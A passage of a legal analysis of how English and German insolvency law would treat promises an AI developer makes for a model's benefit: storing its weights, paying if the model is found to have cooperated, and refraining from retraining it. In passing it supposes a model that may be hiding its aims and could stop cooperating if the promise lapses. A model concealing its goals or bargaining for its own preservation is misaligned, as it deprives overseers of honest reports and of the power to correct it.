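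A foundation can avoid becoming a supplier by giving money instead of services. If it pays 50,000 towards the cost of storage, it gives value for the promise as the developer's customer. Section 233B does not restrict what a customer may do when its supplier becomes insolvent.

### A clause that hands the weights to a trust

The developer might try to protect the weights with a clause that transfers them to a trust as soon as the developer enters administration or liquidation. This would let the developer keep full control of the weights while solvent but put them out of creditors' reach afterwards.

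If the clause is part of the institute's service contract, section 233B probably disables it. The section covers "any other thing" that takes place because of the insolvency procedure, which includes a change of ownership, and DLA Piper reads the phrase as covering any contractual right that insolvency triggers. The institute could argue that the phrase covers only things that concern the supply, because it comes straight after a reference to ending the contract or the supply, and the explanatory notes' only example is a change in payment terms. The clause would then survive, because a transfer of weights has nothing to do with the institute's testing. But the broader reading seems more likely to succeed, because the section's wording is very broad and losing the weights would hinder a rescue far more than a change in payment terms.

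Schedule 4ZZA excludes futures and forwards contracts from the ban, but this exclusion would probably not cover an agreement for the trust to buy the weights for 1,000 when the developer fails. The definition does include a transfer of any kind of property "for a specified price at a future date". However, an insolvency that may never happen is not obviously a future date, and the exclusion is part of a list of financial contracts. If it covered every fixed-price agreement for later delivery, it would exempt an ordinary order for server racks, and little of the ban would remain.

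It would be simpler to put the clause in a separate deed with a trust that supplies nothing to the developer. Section 233B would then not apply, unless a court treats the deed and a service contract signed alongside it as a single bargain.

Changing the trigger would also help. The developer could promise to hand over the weights if it misses two storage payments or retires the model, whether or not it is insolvent. Those events would trigger the clause, not the insolvency procedure. The freeze on earlier rights should not affect the clause either, because the freeze applies only to rights to terminate a contract or supply, not to a right to receive files.

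### The anti-deprivation rule

Even if the clause falls outside section 233B, it must still comply with two other rules. The anti-deprivation rule bars contracts that take assets away from a company when it enters liquidation or administration and so leave its creditors with less. The other rule stops parties from contracting out of the equal treatment of creditors. Cooper explains that an insolvency termination clause does not by itself break either rule.

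The leading decision on the first rule is *Belmont Park Investments v BNY Corporate Trustee Services* (2011). As Cooper summarises it, the UK Supreme Court held that the rule does not invalidate a clause that has a legitimate commercial basis and is not an illegitimate attempt to evade insolvency law.

A clause transferring the only copy of the weights would probably fail this test. Suppose 5 million of the developer's 40 million would come from selling the weights. If the trust took them for nothing, ordinary creditors would share 35 million and their dividend would fall from 4 per cent to 3.5 per cent. The developer would have kept the weights while it was solvent and given them up only when the loss fell on its creditors. A sincere wish to protect the model would not by itself give the clause a commercial basis. A clause that moved 10 million in cash to the trust on insolvency would be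 even harder to defend, because it would cost the creditors twice as much.

The trust's best reply would be that the developer had received something valuable in exchange for the clause. If the model revealed serious security holes because the developer had promised to preserve it, the developer arguably gave the clause in return for that information. No English court seems to have considered whether a benefit from a model, which cannot be a party to the contract, could justify such a clause. A benefit in money would be easier to prove. A research funder that had paid 5 million for the right to take the weights if the developer failed could argue that the creditors had already benefited from its payment.

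A clause that gives the trust only a confidential copy is much more likely to succeed. The developer keeps its own copy, so the creditors lose at most the extra amount a buyer would have paid for exclusive possession. If the second copy lowered the price by 1 million, the dividend would fall from 4 per cent to 3.9 per cent. If nobody wanted to buy a retired model, the creditors would lose nothing. The developer could also point to ordinary reasons for the arrangement, such as preserving a research record or reassuring users who depend on the model.

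Even then, it would be safer for the developer to hand over the copy on the day it retires the model than to wait for insolvency. The transfer would then not depend on the developer's insolvency, so the anti-deprivation rule would be much less likely to apply. An office-holder might still challenge the transfer as a gift made too close to the insolvency, but that risk falls as time passes.

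## How the German administrator chooses whether to perform

In the UK, only a liquidator can disclaim a contract. Germany uses one procedure both to wind companies up and to rescue them, and gives the administrator the same power over contracts in either case. Unlike an English liquidator, a German administrator who refuses to perform a contract under section 103 of the Insolvency Code need not show that it is unprofitable.

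The administrator can choose between performance and refusal only while both sides still have obligations to perform under the contract. Many promises for a model's benefit will not meet this condition, because the promisee has already performed or never owed anything in return. A promisee that has performed ranks with the ordinary creditors, but a promisee that never owed anything will usually receive nothing.

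### When the administrator has a choice

Section 103 of the German Insolvency Code (translated in Schultze & Braun's *Insolvency Code*, 1994) covers contracts in which each side promises its performance in return for the other's. It applies if neither the company nor the other party has fully performed when the court opens insolvency proceedings. If only the other party still has to perform, the administrator demands that performance. If only the company still has to perform, the administrator has no choice to make, and the other party has an ordinary insolvency claim.

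A contract can count as unfinished even when little work remains. In *Urteil IX ZR 70/24* (2025), a dispute over a roof, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) repeated that a builder has not fully performed while the work has repairable defects, even if the customer has accepted it. By the same reasoning, a research institute that owes the developer a safety report has probably not fully performed if the report contains an error it could still correct.

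The relevant date is the opening of the proceedings, which can come some time after the application. The court usually appoints a provisional administrator for the period in between, but the election under section 103 does not exist yet. If the promisee completes its last duty during that period, the administrator will therefore have no election to make when the proceedings open.

Once proceedings open, the Code sets no deadline for the administrator's choice. The other party can demand a decision, and the administrator must then answer without delay. Mayer Brown's *The insolvency administrator's right to choose or reject performance* (2023), a law firm's guide, explains that "without delay" allows a reasonable time, which may last until the creditors' committee has consented or the creditors have held their first meeting. That meeting can be held up to three months after proceedings open.

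A German administrator who does not answer the promisee can no longer insist on performance. So a promisee that wants the contract to continue has little reason to press for an early answer, unless it needs to know whether to keep its staff available. In England, by contrast, a liquidator who leaves a promisee's demand unanswered for 28 days loses the power to disclaim.

The administrator must act as a prudent and conscientious administrator would, and owes the creditors damages for a negligent breach of duty. The Bundesgerichtshof describes the main purpose of section 103 as letting the administrator carry out a contract to the advantage of the estate, the assets from which creditors are paid. The promisee cannot ask the insolvency court to order performance. According to the European e-Justice Portal's *Insolvency/bankruptcy Germany*, the court checks whether the administrator's acts are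 lawful, not whether they are wise, and cannot give instructions.

### The 2002 change of view

German lawyers long disagreed about what happens to the contract while the administrator is deciding. Universität Mannheim's *Vorlesung Insolvenz und Sanierung* (2024), a set of lecture slides, compares the theories. Some academics thought that the opening of proceedings left both sides' claims untouched, and that the administrator's refusal to perform turned the contract into a claim for damages. The Federal Court of Justice used to hold that the opening itself extinguished the claims to performance. On that view, a refusal only confirmed that the claims had ended, and a choice to perform created them anew.

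The court gave up this view on 25 April 2002. It held that the claims survive the opening of insolvency proceedings but that neither side can enforce them. Each party may ordinarily withhold performance until the other performs, and an insolvent company cannot offer full performance. If the administrator chooses to perform, the claims acquire the status of original claims by and against the estate.

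That status matters when the company has already assigned its future income to someone else. Suppose the developer had assigned an institute's future access fees to a bank as security for a loan. If the administrator chooses to perform and spends the estate's money on keeping the model available, the fees for that period go to the estate, not the bank. The court had wanted this result under its old theory too, and in 2002 it found a way to keep it without treating the contract as ended.

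The main consequence for a promisee is that the contract still exists after the administrator refuses to perform. The appeal court in the roofing case thought that a refusal only blocks performance while the proceedings last, so a customer who had not claimed damages could demand performance afterwards. The Bundesgerichtshof overturned the decision on other grounds and did not need to settle the point. Its related *Urteil IX ZR 140/21* (2022) holds that a non-monetary claim becomes a money claim only when it enters the schedule of admitted claims, not when the proceedings open.

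In principle, a foundation could decline to file a claim, keep its right to have the files stored, and assert that right against the developer if it survives the insolvency. The foundation would give up its dividend for a small chance of success, since most failed companies do not survive and the files may be gone by then. Companies that do survive usually do so through an insolvency plan, a settlement approved by the creditors that can reduce old claims.

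### What performance and refusal cost

If the administrator chooses performance, the company's obligations under the contract become priority costs under section 55 of the Code. The administrator takes over the contract on its existing terms and cannot choose to perform it at a lower price.

Under section 61 of the Code, an administrator who creates a priority cost that the estate cannot pay in full is also personally liable in damages to the creditor, unless the administrator could not have known at the time that the estate would probably fall short. Some priority creditors must wait six months before they can enforce their claims, but creditors under a contract that the administrator chose to perform do not.

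An administrator who chose to perform the payment promise would therefore have to hold back up to 10 million for five years. Meanwhile, the ordinary creditors would share the other 30 million. They would receive the money held back only if the researchers found that the model had not cooperated.

A refusal costs the estate far less, because the other party's claim for non-performance is an ordinary insolvency claim. According to Mayer Brown, the administrator nets the value of what each side would have received, and the other party claims any balance in its favour. The 2022 ruling on air passengers' rights confirms that an administrator does not create a priority cost merely by leaving an old contract unperformed.

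### Work done before the insolvency

Section 105 applies when the other party has performed part of a contract before insolvency proceedings open. If the performance is divisible, payment for that part remains an ordinary insolvency claim, even if the administrator chooses to perform the rest of the contract. Without this rule, an administrator who needed next month's electricity would have to pay last year's bills in full or refuse the contract and negotiate a new one, perhaps on worse terms.

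In the roofing case, the insolvent party was a roofer who had worked on a building in Wilhelmshaven and was claiming a final payment of €68,667.98 when he became insolvent. The customer complained of defects, and the roofer's administrator refused to do any more work. The lower courts held that no payment was due, because the customer had not accepted the roof and did not have to. The Bundesgerichtshof held instead that a divisible contract splits in two when the proceedings open, whatever the administrator later chooses. The administrator could therefore claim payment for the sound part of the work, less the cost of repairing the defects. The court sent the case back to establish the amount.

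The court interpreted "divisible" as broadly as possible. A performance is divisible if someone, if necessary an expert, can objectively determine the value of the finished part and its share of the price. The court gave the transfer of a piece of land as an example of an indivisible performance and mentioned an earlier case about a flat fee that could not be broken down into individual services.

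Suppose an institute agreed to test the developer's models once a year for five years in return for 10 million if the model turned out to have cooperated. The institute had completed three rounds when the proceedings opened, and the administrator wants the other two. If each round is worth the same, 4 million of the possible payment has priority and 6 million remains an ordinary claim.

The institute could argue that its fee is indivisible, because it earns either 10 million or nothing. Winning that argument might hurt the institute, because the administrator would have a much stronger reason to refuse two more rounds of tests if choosing them gave the whole 10 million priority.

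### Paying for cooperation that the administrator may get anyway

If all five rounds of the institute's contract are still to come, the administrator must decide whether performance would bring the estate more than it costs. With a 50 per cent chance of a favourable finding, the expected cost of performance is 5 million.

The estate gets little for that money. The administrator already controls the weights and can run, question, retrain or sell the model without anyone's permission or paying the institute. The model has no contract to withdraw from. The institute can withhold its tests, but these help the creditors only if they raise the sale price of the failed company's models. In Nardo's scheme, the outstanding duty is a public recommendation to work for the developer, which is worth even less once the developer has closed.

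The one serious argument for paying is that, if the model really was hiding its aims, it may have been cooperating because of the promise and could stop if it learned that nobody would keep that promise. Controlling the files does not give the administrator an honest list of the model's security holes. A bidder who understood this might offer more for a model whose deal was still in force.

If the bidder offered 8 million more, the gain would exceed the expected cost of 5 million but not the possible cost of 10 million, and a cautious administrator would probably base the decision on the larger figure. The administrator also has cheaper options, such as refusing the old contract and offering the institute 500,000 for a shorter inquiry, or leaving the buyer to make its own deal with the model. The administrator therefore seems likely to perform only if the payment is small compared with the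 model's value, or if most of the contract is for something else the estate needs.

If the administrator chose performance, another difficulty for the institute would be that the administrator controlled the logs, staff and access on which the finding depends, while a favourable finding would cost the estate up to 10 million. A contract of this kind should specify who keeps the evidence.

### When the promisee has already finished

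In many deals the promisee will have finished performing its side long before the payment falls due. If it finished before the proceedings opened, the administrator has no election to make, and the promisee has an ordinary claim to a payment that may never fall due.

The promisee is in this position because it performed first and so gave up its right to withhold performance. According to Goethe-Universität Frankfurt's teaching notes *Kaufvertrag, Käufer in Insolvenz*, the treatment of an unpaid seller when the buyer is insolvent depends partly on whether the seller had given up its contractual defences in this way.

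An English liquidator would pay a dividend on an estimate of this claim. Under section 191 of the German Code, the administrator instead sets aside the dividend on the full conditional claim and pays it out only if the condition is met. At the final distribution, the administrator deposits the money unless the condition has become so unlikely to be met that the claim is worthless.

The Code discounts a debt that is not yet due at the statutory rate of interest, normally 4 per cent a year, without compounding. The 10 million due in five years is therefore worth 10 million divided by 1.2, or about 8.33 million, and the dividend on that is about 333,000. A court might hold that the discount applies only to debts that are certain to fall due, in which case the administrator would set aside 400,000.

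The table shows what the promisee would receive in each situation, assuming the discount applies. For the refusal, the further assumptions are that the administrator puts the chance of a favourable finding at 50 per cent and that the institute saves 1 million by not carrying out the tests.

| Position when proceedings open | Rank of the claim | Amount received |
|---|---|---|
| Five rounds of tests to come, administrator performs | Priority cost | 10 million, if the finding is favourable |
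| Three rounds done and two to come, administrator performs | 4 million priority, 6 million ordinary | About 4.18 million, if the finding is favourable |
| Five rounds to come, administrator refuses | Ordinary, for the estimated loss | About 127,000 |
| Promisee has finished | Ordinary, with the dividend set aside | About 333,000, if the finding is favourable |
| Promisee never owed anything | Subordinated | Nothing |

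### Promises that nobody paid for

Section 103 does not apply to a promise for which the promisee gives nothing, so the administrator can ignore such a promise without making an election. Section 39 ranks claims to a gratuitous performance behind all ordinary insolvency claims, the interest on those claims since the proceedings opened, the creditors' costs of taking part in the proceedings, and fines.

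A foundation that holds a notarised promise of a 10 million gift is in this class. Notarisation makes the promise binding but does not improve its rank. In the running example, the available assets would have to be some 25 times larger before the foundation received anything. Creditors of this rank file claims only if the court asks them to, and they cannot vote at creditors' meetings. In England, a promise by deed should rank equally with other ordinary claims.

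Much therefore depends on what counts as gratuitous. Bitter (2026), in *Insolvenzanfechtung wegen Unentgeltlichkeit (§ 134 InsO) und Teilanfechtung*, quotes the Federal Court of Justice's current definition. A performance between two parties is gratuitous if, under the terms of their transaction, the giver is to receive nothing of corresponding value. The parties' own beliefs do not matter. The definition comes from the rule that lets an administrator reclaim gifts, but section 39 uses the same word, and a court would probably give it the same meaning.

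The court applied this definition strictly in July 2025. A husband who later became insolvent had been paying the interest and principal on a bank loan for his wife's property. The court treated the interest as paid for value, because it resembled rent and he had a duty to help house the family. It treated the principal repayments as gratuitous, because they increased her wealth. It did not count her housework and childcare as a return for these repayments, since she was only fulfilling her own duty to the family. Bitter criticises this reasoning, arguing that the law regards housework and paid work as equal contributions.

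The decision makes it harder to argue that a model's cooperation is given in exchange for a promise. The developer may have received something very valuable, but the foundation did not supply it, and the developer already owned the model and whatever it produced. A court could say that the payment did not buy the cooperation, just as it did not buy the housework. A promisee would have a better answer if it had itself undertaken to help bring about that cooperation, such as by explaining the offer to the model and vouching for it.

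The decision also suggests that a court may split a single promise. Suppose the developer promised 10 million for a trusted person's recommendation that was worth 100,000 at most. A court could treat the other 9.9 million as a gift and subordinate it. The trusted person would then receive a dividend of 4,000 on the remaining 100,000.

The storage promise would rank equally low if the foundation gave nothing for it. If the foundation had paid for all 25 years in advance, it would have an ordinary claim. Discounted at the statutory rate, the claim would be worth about 683,000 and pay a dividend of about 27,000. A foundation that paid 45,000 a year would be in a stronger position, because neither side would have finished performing the contract and continuing it would earn the estate 5,000 a year. But an administrator who chose to perform would commit the estate for decades, and might refuse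 for that reason alone. A contract that either side could end on a few months' notice would be easier for the administrator to keep, although it would give the model less assurance.

The restraint promise has no obvious money value to enter in the schedule. During the proceedings, ordinary creditors can pursue their claims only under the Code's procedure and cannot enforce them individually. It is less clear whether that bar covers a promise simply not to do something. However, an administrator who retrained the model would only be leaving the company's old promise unperformed, and any damages would be an ordinary claim at best.

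### Leases, staff and hired experts

Sections 108 to 113 exclude some contracts from the election. Leases of land and premises continue automatically, as do contracts under which the company receives services, including employment contracts. Rent and wages for the period after proceedings open are priority costs, while earlier arrears are ordinary claims. The administrator can end either kind of contract on three months' notice to the end of a month, however long the contract had left, and the other party then has an ordinary claim for its loss.

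Suppose the weights are on disks in a data hall that the developer rents for 200,000 a month, with eight years left on the lease. The proceedings open on 10 March and the administrator gives notice the same day. The lease then ends on 30 June, and somebody has to move or wipe the disks by that date. The rent from 10 March to 30 June, about 740,000, has priority. During that time the landlord cannot terminate the lease over rent the developer missed before the insolvency application. An account with a cloud provider is not a lease of premises, so section 103 would probably apply to it.

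The rules are less favorable to a foundation that keeps its copy of the weights in a room it rents in the developer's building. The lease continues, but if the administrator sells the building, the buyer can end the lease on statutory notice. Rent paid in advance counts only for the month in which the proceedings open, or also for the following month if they open after the 15th. A foundation that had paid ten years' rent in advance might therefore have to pay again or move out.

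The contract for the institute's annual tests could be for a service or for a finished piece of work. If the developer ordered a specific report, the administrator can choose under section 103 whether to perform. If the tests are a service, the contract continues, the institute's pay for the notice period has priority, and the institute can also give notice. The same notice period applies to the developer's employees, so the researchers best placed to judge whether a model cooperated may be gone within four months.

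An outside expert's contract might end sooner. Under sections 115 and 116, a contract to manage a matter on the company's behalf ends automatically when the proceedings open. In *Urteil IX ZR 69/21* (2022), the Bundesgerichtshof explained that this rule would normally cover a company auditor's contract, which survives only because another section of the Code protects it. An expert hired by the developer to decide whether its model had kept a deal has no such protection. If a court classed the expert's contract the same way, the expert would lose the job as soon as the proceedings opened. The foundation could avoid this by hiring the expert itself.

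### When the management stays in control

A German court can leave an insolvent company's management in charge, supervised by a court-appointed monitor. The company has to submit a coherent and complete plan, and the court must know of nothing to suggest that the plan rests on false facts. Under section 279 of the Code, the company itself then chooses whether to perform a contract, and is supposed to do so in agreement with the monitor.

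The directors who made a promise to a model could therefore be the people who decide whether to keep it. They may feel bound by it, or may hope to keep making such deals after a rescue. A developer known for breaking its promises would find its next model harder to persuade, which gives the directors a business reason to perform that an outside administrator selling the assets would not have. But the directors must put creditors' interests first, and since 2021 they have been personally liable on the same terms as an administrator. Paying 10 million to protect the company's reputation with its models would be hard to defend to creditors receiving 4 per cent of their claims.

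### Selling the business

As in Britain, the administrator can sell the business and leave its debts behind. Someone who buys a German business and continues it under the same name normally becomes liable for its debts, but the courts do not apply that rule to a sale by an insolvency administrator. A buyer could therefore keep using the developer's name without owing the foundation anything.

Creditors have more say over the sale than they would in a British administration. According to the European e-Justice Portal, the administrator needs approval from the creditors' meeting or committee to sell the whole enterprise. A sale without approval is still valid, although the administrator may be liable for it. The meeting decides by the value of the claims voted, so the foundation would have only about 1 per cent of the votes. Because its claim is conditional, it could vote only if the meeting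 or the court allowed it to. A creditor can ask the court to cancel a resolution that harms the creditors' common interest, but losing a model would not normally harm that interest.

The need for approval can still give a promisee time that it would not have in Britain, where administrators sometimes sell a business on the day they are appointed. That time may be short. For a large company, the court must appoint a provisional creditors' committee before the proceedings open, and a committee can act faster than a creditors' meeting. A foundation that wants a copy of the weights should therefore write to the committee as well as the administrator.

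## German limits on clauses that take effect on insolvency

A promisee might want the contract to settle what happens if the developer becomes insolvent, instead of having to ask an administrator or a creditors' committee for a copy of the weights. The contract could let the promisee terminate as soon as the developer files for insolvency, or transfer the weights to a foundation on that day. Section 119 of the Insolvency Code limits both kinds of clause. It voids any advance agreement that excludes or restricts sections 103 to 118, and so protects the administrator's election.

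The Code does not mention insolvency termination clauses. The government's draft would have expressly banned them, but parliament's legal affairs committee removed the ban because it feared the ban would hinder rescues. German lawyers then disagreed for years about whether parliament had meant to allow the clauses or to leave the question to the courts. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) has since addressed the clauses in three main rulings.

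Section 119 matters only where the administrator would otherwise have a right of election. Schmitz (2015), in *Lösungsklauseln in der Insolvenz, insbesondere § 8 Abs. 2 VOB/B*, points out that it does not apply to a contract that binds only one party, such as a promise of a gift. Section 119 therefore does not invalidate a clause that takes effect on insolvency in a notarised gift promise to a foundation, although the promise still ranks behind ordinary claims.

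### The electricity contract

Clifford Chance's *BGH entscheidet über die Wirksamkeit von Lösungsklauseln* (2013) describes the BGH's ruling of 15 November 2012 on a business customer's electricity contract, which ended automatically if the customer applied for insolvency. After an insolvency application, the provisional administrator thought the clause was void but needed the electricity, so he signed a new contract at higher prices. He then refused to pay more than the old price. The supplier sued for the difference and won in two lower courts, but the BGH dismissed the claim.

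The BGH reasoned that the election would be worth little if suppliers could end every contract favourable to the estate before the administrator had the power to choose. Section 119 therefore has to apply before proceedings open. According to the passages Schmitz quotes, it applies at least from the point when an admissible application makes the opening of proceedings a serious prospect. The court did not think this unfair to the supplier, whose claims for new deliveries become priority costs if the administrator chooses performance.

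It made an exception for clauses that match a termination right the law already provides. Clauses triggered by something other than insolvency, such as late payment, also remain valid.

Clifford Chance found the fairness argument weak for the weeks between the insolvency application and the opening of proceedings. Most provisional administrators cannot create priority costs, so a supplier that keeps delivering in that period may end up with an ordinary claim and may also have to return payments it received. The firm advised suppliers to insist on frequent payment in advance.

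### The unfinished building

Four years later, in its *Urteil vom 7. April 2016* (2016), the BGH upheld a termination clause in a building contract. A client had ordered a commercial building for a flat €1.66 million, and a guarantor had promised to cover the builder's obligations up to €166,000. The builder applied for insolvency in April 2012. The client terminated the contract under Germany's standard building terms, which allow this when a builder applies for insolvency, and hired other firms to finish the work. It put the extra cost at €382,744. The guarantor refused to pay, arguing that the clause was void and that the builder therefore owed no damages.

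German law already lets a client end a building contract at any time, but the client must then normally pay the full price less whatever the builder saves. The standard terms are much harsher on the builder, because the client pays only for finished work and can claim damages for the unfinished work.

The appeal court thought this difference made the clause void. The BGH disagreed, because a client can also terminate for good cause, without paying for unbuilt work, if the builder has destroyed the trust between them. A builder normally destroys that trust by applying for its own insolvency. The builder may have been legally obliged to apply, but it is still responsible for having run out of money.

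The court also considered the effect of making the client wait for the administrator's election. In a building case this can take a long time, because defects, penalties and delays all affect the calculation, and the site stands idle in the meantime. Clients also choose a builder for its skill and reliability, and an administrator who depends on unpaid subcontractors cannot offer the same assurance.

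Many commentators had argued that any rescue of a builder depends on its order book, which this clause destroys. The BGH accepted that the creditors had a constitutionally protected interest in the contract, but held that the client's interest normally outweighs it considerably. It saw no conflict with the electricity case, which it confined to continuing supplies of goods or energy.

### The school buses

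Those two rulings left most other contracts uncertain, including contracts for data storage or for research on a model. The BGH gave a more general test on 27 October 2022. A local authority had hired a bus company to take children to school. The contract, reproduced in the teaching cases in *InsR II*, treated an insolvency application as good cause for immediate termination. The company applied for insolvency, the court appointed a provisional administrator, and the authority terminated the contract. The company's administrator sued for the agreed payments to the end of the term, less the costs saved.

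Under the test reported in Luther's *Termination in the event of insolvency* (2025), a clause is void if the insolvency alone is enough to end the contract, the clause differs from the termination rights the law provides in its conditions or consequences, and there was no legitimate reason for the difference, judged objectively as of the time the parties signed.

One legitimate reason for such a clause is that the contract is part of an attempt to restructure the company, and the clause limits the other party's risk if the attempt fails. Another is that the law allows that kind of contract to be terminated for good cause, and insolvency typically puts its performance at risk. GvW's *Validity of Insolvency-Based Exit Clauses* (2023) lists some of the risks the court had in mind, such as unreliable performance and the loss of warranty claims and maintenance.

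A party to whom the insolvent company owes money does not have the same freedom, and its clause is void if it gives broader termination rights than the law does. The court thought other rules already protect such a party, because it can withhold its own performance until it is paid, or if it becomes apparent after signing that the company cannot pay.

The court sent the case back without deciding whether the authority's clause was valid. It asked for findings on whether the authority had reason, when it signed, to expect missed journeys after an insolvency application, and on whether accidents might have gone uninsured.

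Luther notes that a party may not use even a valid clause in bad faith, for example to extract a higher price or to escape a contract that the insolvency does not endanger.

The law is less clear when a court leaves the insolvent company's management in charge. In 2016 the BGH said that this made no difference to a building contract. In 2022, according to GvW, the court mentioned in passing that a general ban on insolvency-triggered clauses might be possible in such cases. A promisee therefore has less reason to rely on an insolvency trigger if it expects the developer's directors to stay in control.

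### Which promisees could leave

Suppose a cloud provider's contract lets it close the developer's account and delete the weights when the developer applies for insolvency. The clause is almost certainly void because the developer owes the provider money. The British ban on insolvency termination clauses has a similar effect, but German judges reached this result without a specific statute.

A research institute that tests the developer's models in return for the payment promise is in the same position. The developer owes it money, so the institute cannot use the insolvency as a reason to end the contract.

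A foundation that pays the developer 45,000 a year to store a model has a better case, because it is owed a service. German law lets either party end a long-term contract for good cause, and the foundation could argue that a developer without money might lose irreplaceable files. An administrator would answer that keeping files on a disk takes no special skill, and that the estate needs customers who pay on time. The foundation's case would be stronger if the contract recorded, from the start, why insolvency would endanger the files.

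Termination would still do little to help the model, because it would free the foundation from paying and perhaps entitle it to damages, but would not by itself give the foundation the weights.

The foundation might also not keep the full financial benefit of terminating. In the BGH's *Urteil vom 19. Oktober 2023* (2023), a client had terminated several contracts with a metalworking firm after learning of its insolvency application. The firm's administrator claimed about €182,000 for finished work. The client tried to set this debt off against damages of about €383,000 from another project that it had terminated at the same time. The court held that the administrator could disregard the set-off even if the termination was valid, because the set-off used up money that should have gone to all the creditors.

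Suppose the foundation has damages of 500,000 from the storage contract and owes the developer 300,000 under a separate research contract. With a set-off, it would pay nothing and receive 4 per cent of the remaining 200,000, which is 8,000. Without one, it must pay the 300,000 and receives 20,000 on its own claim, which leaves it 288,000 worse off.

### Source code transferred in advance

A promisee that mainly wants the files can try to acquire them before the insolvency, subject to a condition. The BGH accepted such an arrangement on 17 November 2005 (IX ZR 162/04). A software company and its business partner had agreed that either could terminate their contract if continuing it became unreasonable. On termination, the source code and the rights to exploit it would pass to the partner for a payment. The company became insolvent and its administrator refused to perform. The partner terminated,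 and the court held that the rights had passed to the partner.

The result depends on a distinction in German law between a promise to transfer something and the transfer itself. If the company had only promised to hand over the code later, its administrator could have refused, leaving the partner with an ordinary claim for damages. But the parties had already agreed on the transfer of the rights and had only made its effect depend on a future event. The company had nothing left to do, so the administrator's refusal to perform the contract did not undo the transfer.

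The Insolvency Code generally stops anyone from acquiring rights in the estate's assets after proceedings open. A conditional transfer can still take effect after that if the asset already exists when proceedings open and the company can no longer withdraw the transfer on its own. Under the Civil Code, if the company or its administrator sells the asset to someone else before the condition is met, the sale is generally ineffective to the extent that it would defeat the recipient's right.

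The clause also had to comply with section 119. It helped that either party could terminate if continuing became unreasonable for any serious reason, whether or not anyone was insolvent. The lecture slides *Lösungsklauseln in der Insolvenz* (2013) classify termination on this ground as independent of insolvency. It did not matter that the partner's actual reason for terminating was the administrator's refusal.

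### A similar clause for model weights

A clause that passes the weights to the foundation "when insolvency proceedings open" would lack that protection. If it formed part of an unfinished reciprocal contract, a court would probably hold it void, because the administrator would lose the contract's main asset before choosing whether to perform. A clause triggered by the administrator's refusal to perform would be little better, because it would penalise that choice.

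The developer could follow the 2005 model more closely. Suppose the foundation pays for storage, and either party can terminate the contract for good cause, including failure to maintain the files for 30 days after a warning. The parties agree now that if the foundation terminates, a specified copy of the weights becomes its property for a payment of 50,000. The developer later becomes insolvent, and its administrator refuses to perform the contract and stops maintaining the files. The foundation gives its warning, waits 30 days, terminates and pays. By the reasoning of the 2005 case, the copy should then belong to the foundation.

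The weakest point is that an advance transfer of "all rights in the model" may transfer very little if no exclusive right in the weights exists. Copyright normally protects source code written by programmers, and the developer can assign rights to exploit it without handing anything over. But it is doubtful whether copyright protects weights, because a training process produces them and no human author chooses the numbers. German property law covers only physical objects, so nobody can own a file in the way that they own a disk.

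The parties can avoid much of this doubt by copying the weights onto a particular disk, identifying it by serial number, and agreeing that ownership of the disk passes when the condition is met. A clause covering "a copy" on a cloud provider's servers would not work in the same way, because the developer does not own those servers and nobody could say which disk was meant. The disk should also be kept out of the administrator's reach, because if it is in the developer's data hall and someone wipes it during the 30 days, the foundation will acquire an empty disk and a claim for damages.

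The clause would also have to survive a challenge by the administrator. In its 2016 ruling, the BGH restated a rule for contracts that are balanced in general but disadvantage the company specifically in insolvency. Under it, the administrator may be able to remove the harmful clause alone, if that clause goes beyond what the law would provide and the purpose of the contract does not require it. The rule has a similar aim to the English anti-deprivation rule, but works through the administrator's power to challenge past transactions.

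As in England, a clause that gives the foundation a second, confidential copy would therefore be much easier to defend than one that transfers the only copy, especially if it also applies when a solvent developer neglects the files.

Such a clause would suit the storage promise. It does not help with the payment promise, and it helps with the restraint promise only by ensuring that an unaltered copy survives.

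### When a licence escapes the election

A promisee may not need to own anything if it has a lasting right to use the model. An institute could, for example, take a licence from the developer to run a retired model on its own computers. If the developer then became insolvent, the institute would want to know whether the administrator could withdraw the licence.

Mayer Brown says licence agreements are often subject to the election, so the institute needs to know when one party has fully performed a licence. In a 2015 trade mark case, the BGH held that a licence bought for a single price is normally fully performed once the licensor has granted it and the licensee has paid. An institute that pays 200,000 for a permanent licence and receives the files at once therefore has a good chance of keeping it.

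If an institute pays 20,000 a year to use a model on the developer's servers and the developer becomes insolvent, the administrator can refuse to perform the contract. This is because neither side has finished performing, since the developer still has to keep the servers running and the institute still has to keep paying.

Many licences fall between these cases. The institute may have paid in full while the developer still owes it updates or technical help. If the institute has no duties left, the administrator has no election to make, but the institute has only an ordinary claim for the promised updates. If the institute also owes the developer regular reports, both sides may still have duties to perform, which could give the administrator an election. Putting the reports and updates in a separate contract would be safer, although a court could treat two closely linked contracts as one.

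Lawyers disagree about when the licensor has fully performed a licence with continuing fees. Some see granting the licence as a single act, like a sale, so the licensor has performed on the first day. Others think the licensor has to keep allowing the use until the term ends, as a landlord does. A draft section 108a would have protected licences in the licensor's insolvency, but it never became law. At a 2008 Bundestag hearing on the draft, one speaker said that, because of section 103, no wording in a licence contract could make it safe at the time.

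Lawyers also disagree about whether the licence can outlast the contract. In a software case, the BGH (2012) held that a sub-licence usually survives if the main licence ends through the main licensee's failure to pay. Some lawyers infer that a licence resembles a property right and so would survive an administrator's refusal to perform the contract.

At a symposium covered by INDat Report (2012), Professor McGuire objected to the view that the licence is independent of the contract. On that view, a licensor who terminated the contract because the licensee had broken its promises might still be unable to stop the licensee's use. McGuire preferred to protect the whole contract, including the licensee's duties, but thought only the courts or parliament could bring this about. The 2012 ruling also did not concern a licensor's insolvency, so it only indirectly supports a licensee whose licensor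 is insolvent.

The argument from property has a further weakness for model weights, because a licence can resemble a property right only if it derives from an exclusive right. If the law gives the developer no exclusive right in the weights, the licence is little more than a promise not to object. An institute that already has the files would then depend more on the terms under which it received them, such as a duty to keep them secret or return them, than on the licence.

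### The dropped 2020 proposal

In 2020 the German government proposed to let some companies end contracts before becoming insolvent. The proposal was part of a bill on preventive restructuring, a procedure for companies that can still pay their debts but expect to be unable to later. If the restructuring depended on changing or ending an unfinished reciprocal contract and the other party refused, the company could have asked a court to end the contract. The other party could then have claimed damages, which the restructuring plan could have reduced.

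Under that rule, a developer in financial difficulty might have ended a 25-year storage contract while its directors were still in charge. Critics objected that a company which could still pay its debts should keep its contracts, and that landlords and suppliers would bear the cost of other people's restructurings. The Bundestag's legal affairs committee removed the provisions, and parliament passed the rest of the bill in December 2020.

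The Act still allows a plan to reduce existing debts if creditors holding three-quarters of the claims in each group agree. Under a reciprocal contract, a plan can reduce only debts for which the other party has already performed. It could therefore reduce the 10 million promised to an institute that had finished its tests, even though the money was not yet due. It could not do so if the institute still had all its tests to do. The Act also stops the other party from terminating the contract merely because the company has used the procedure.

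### The EU directive on insolvency law

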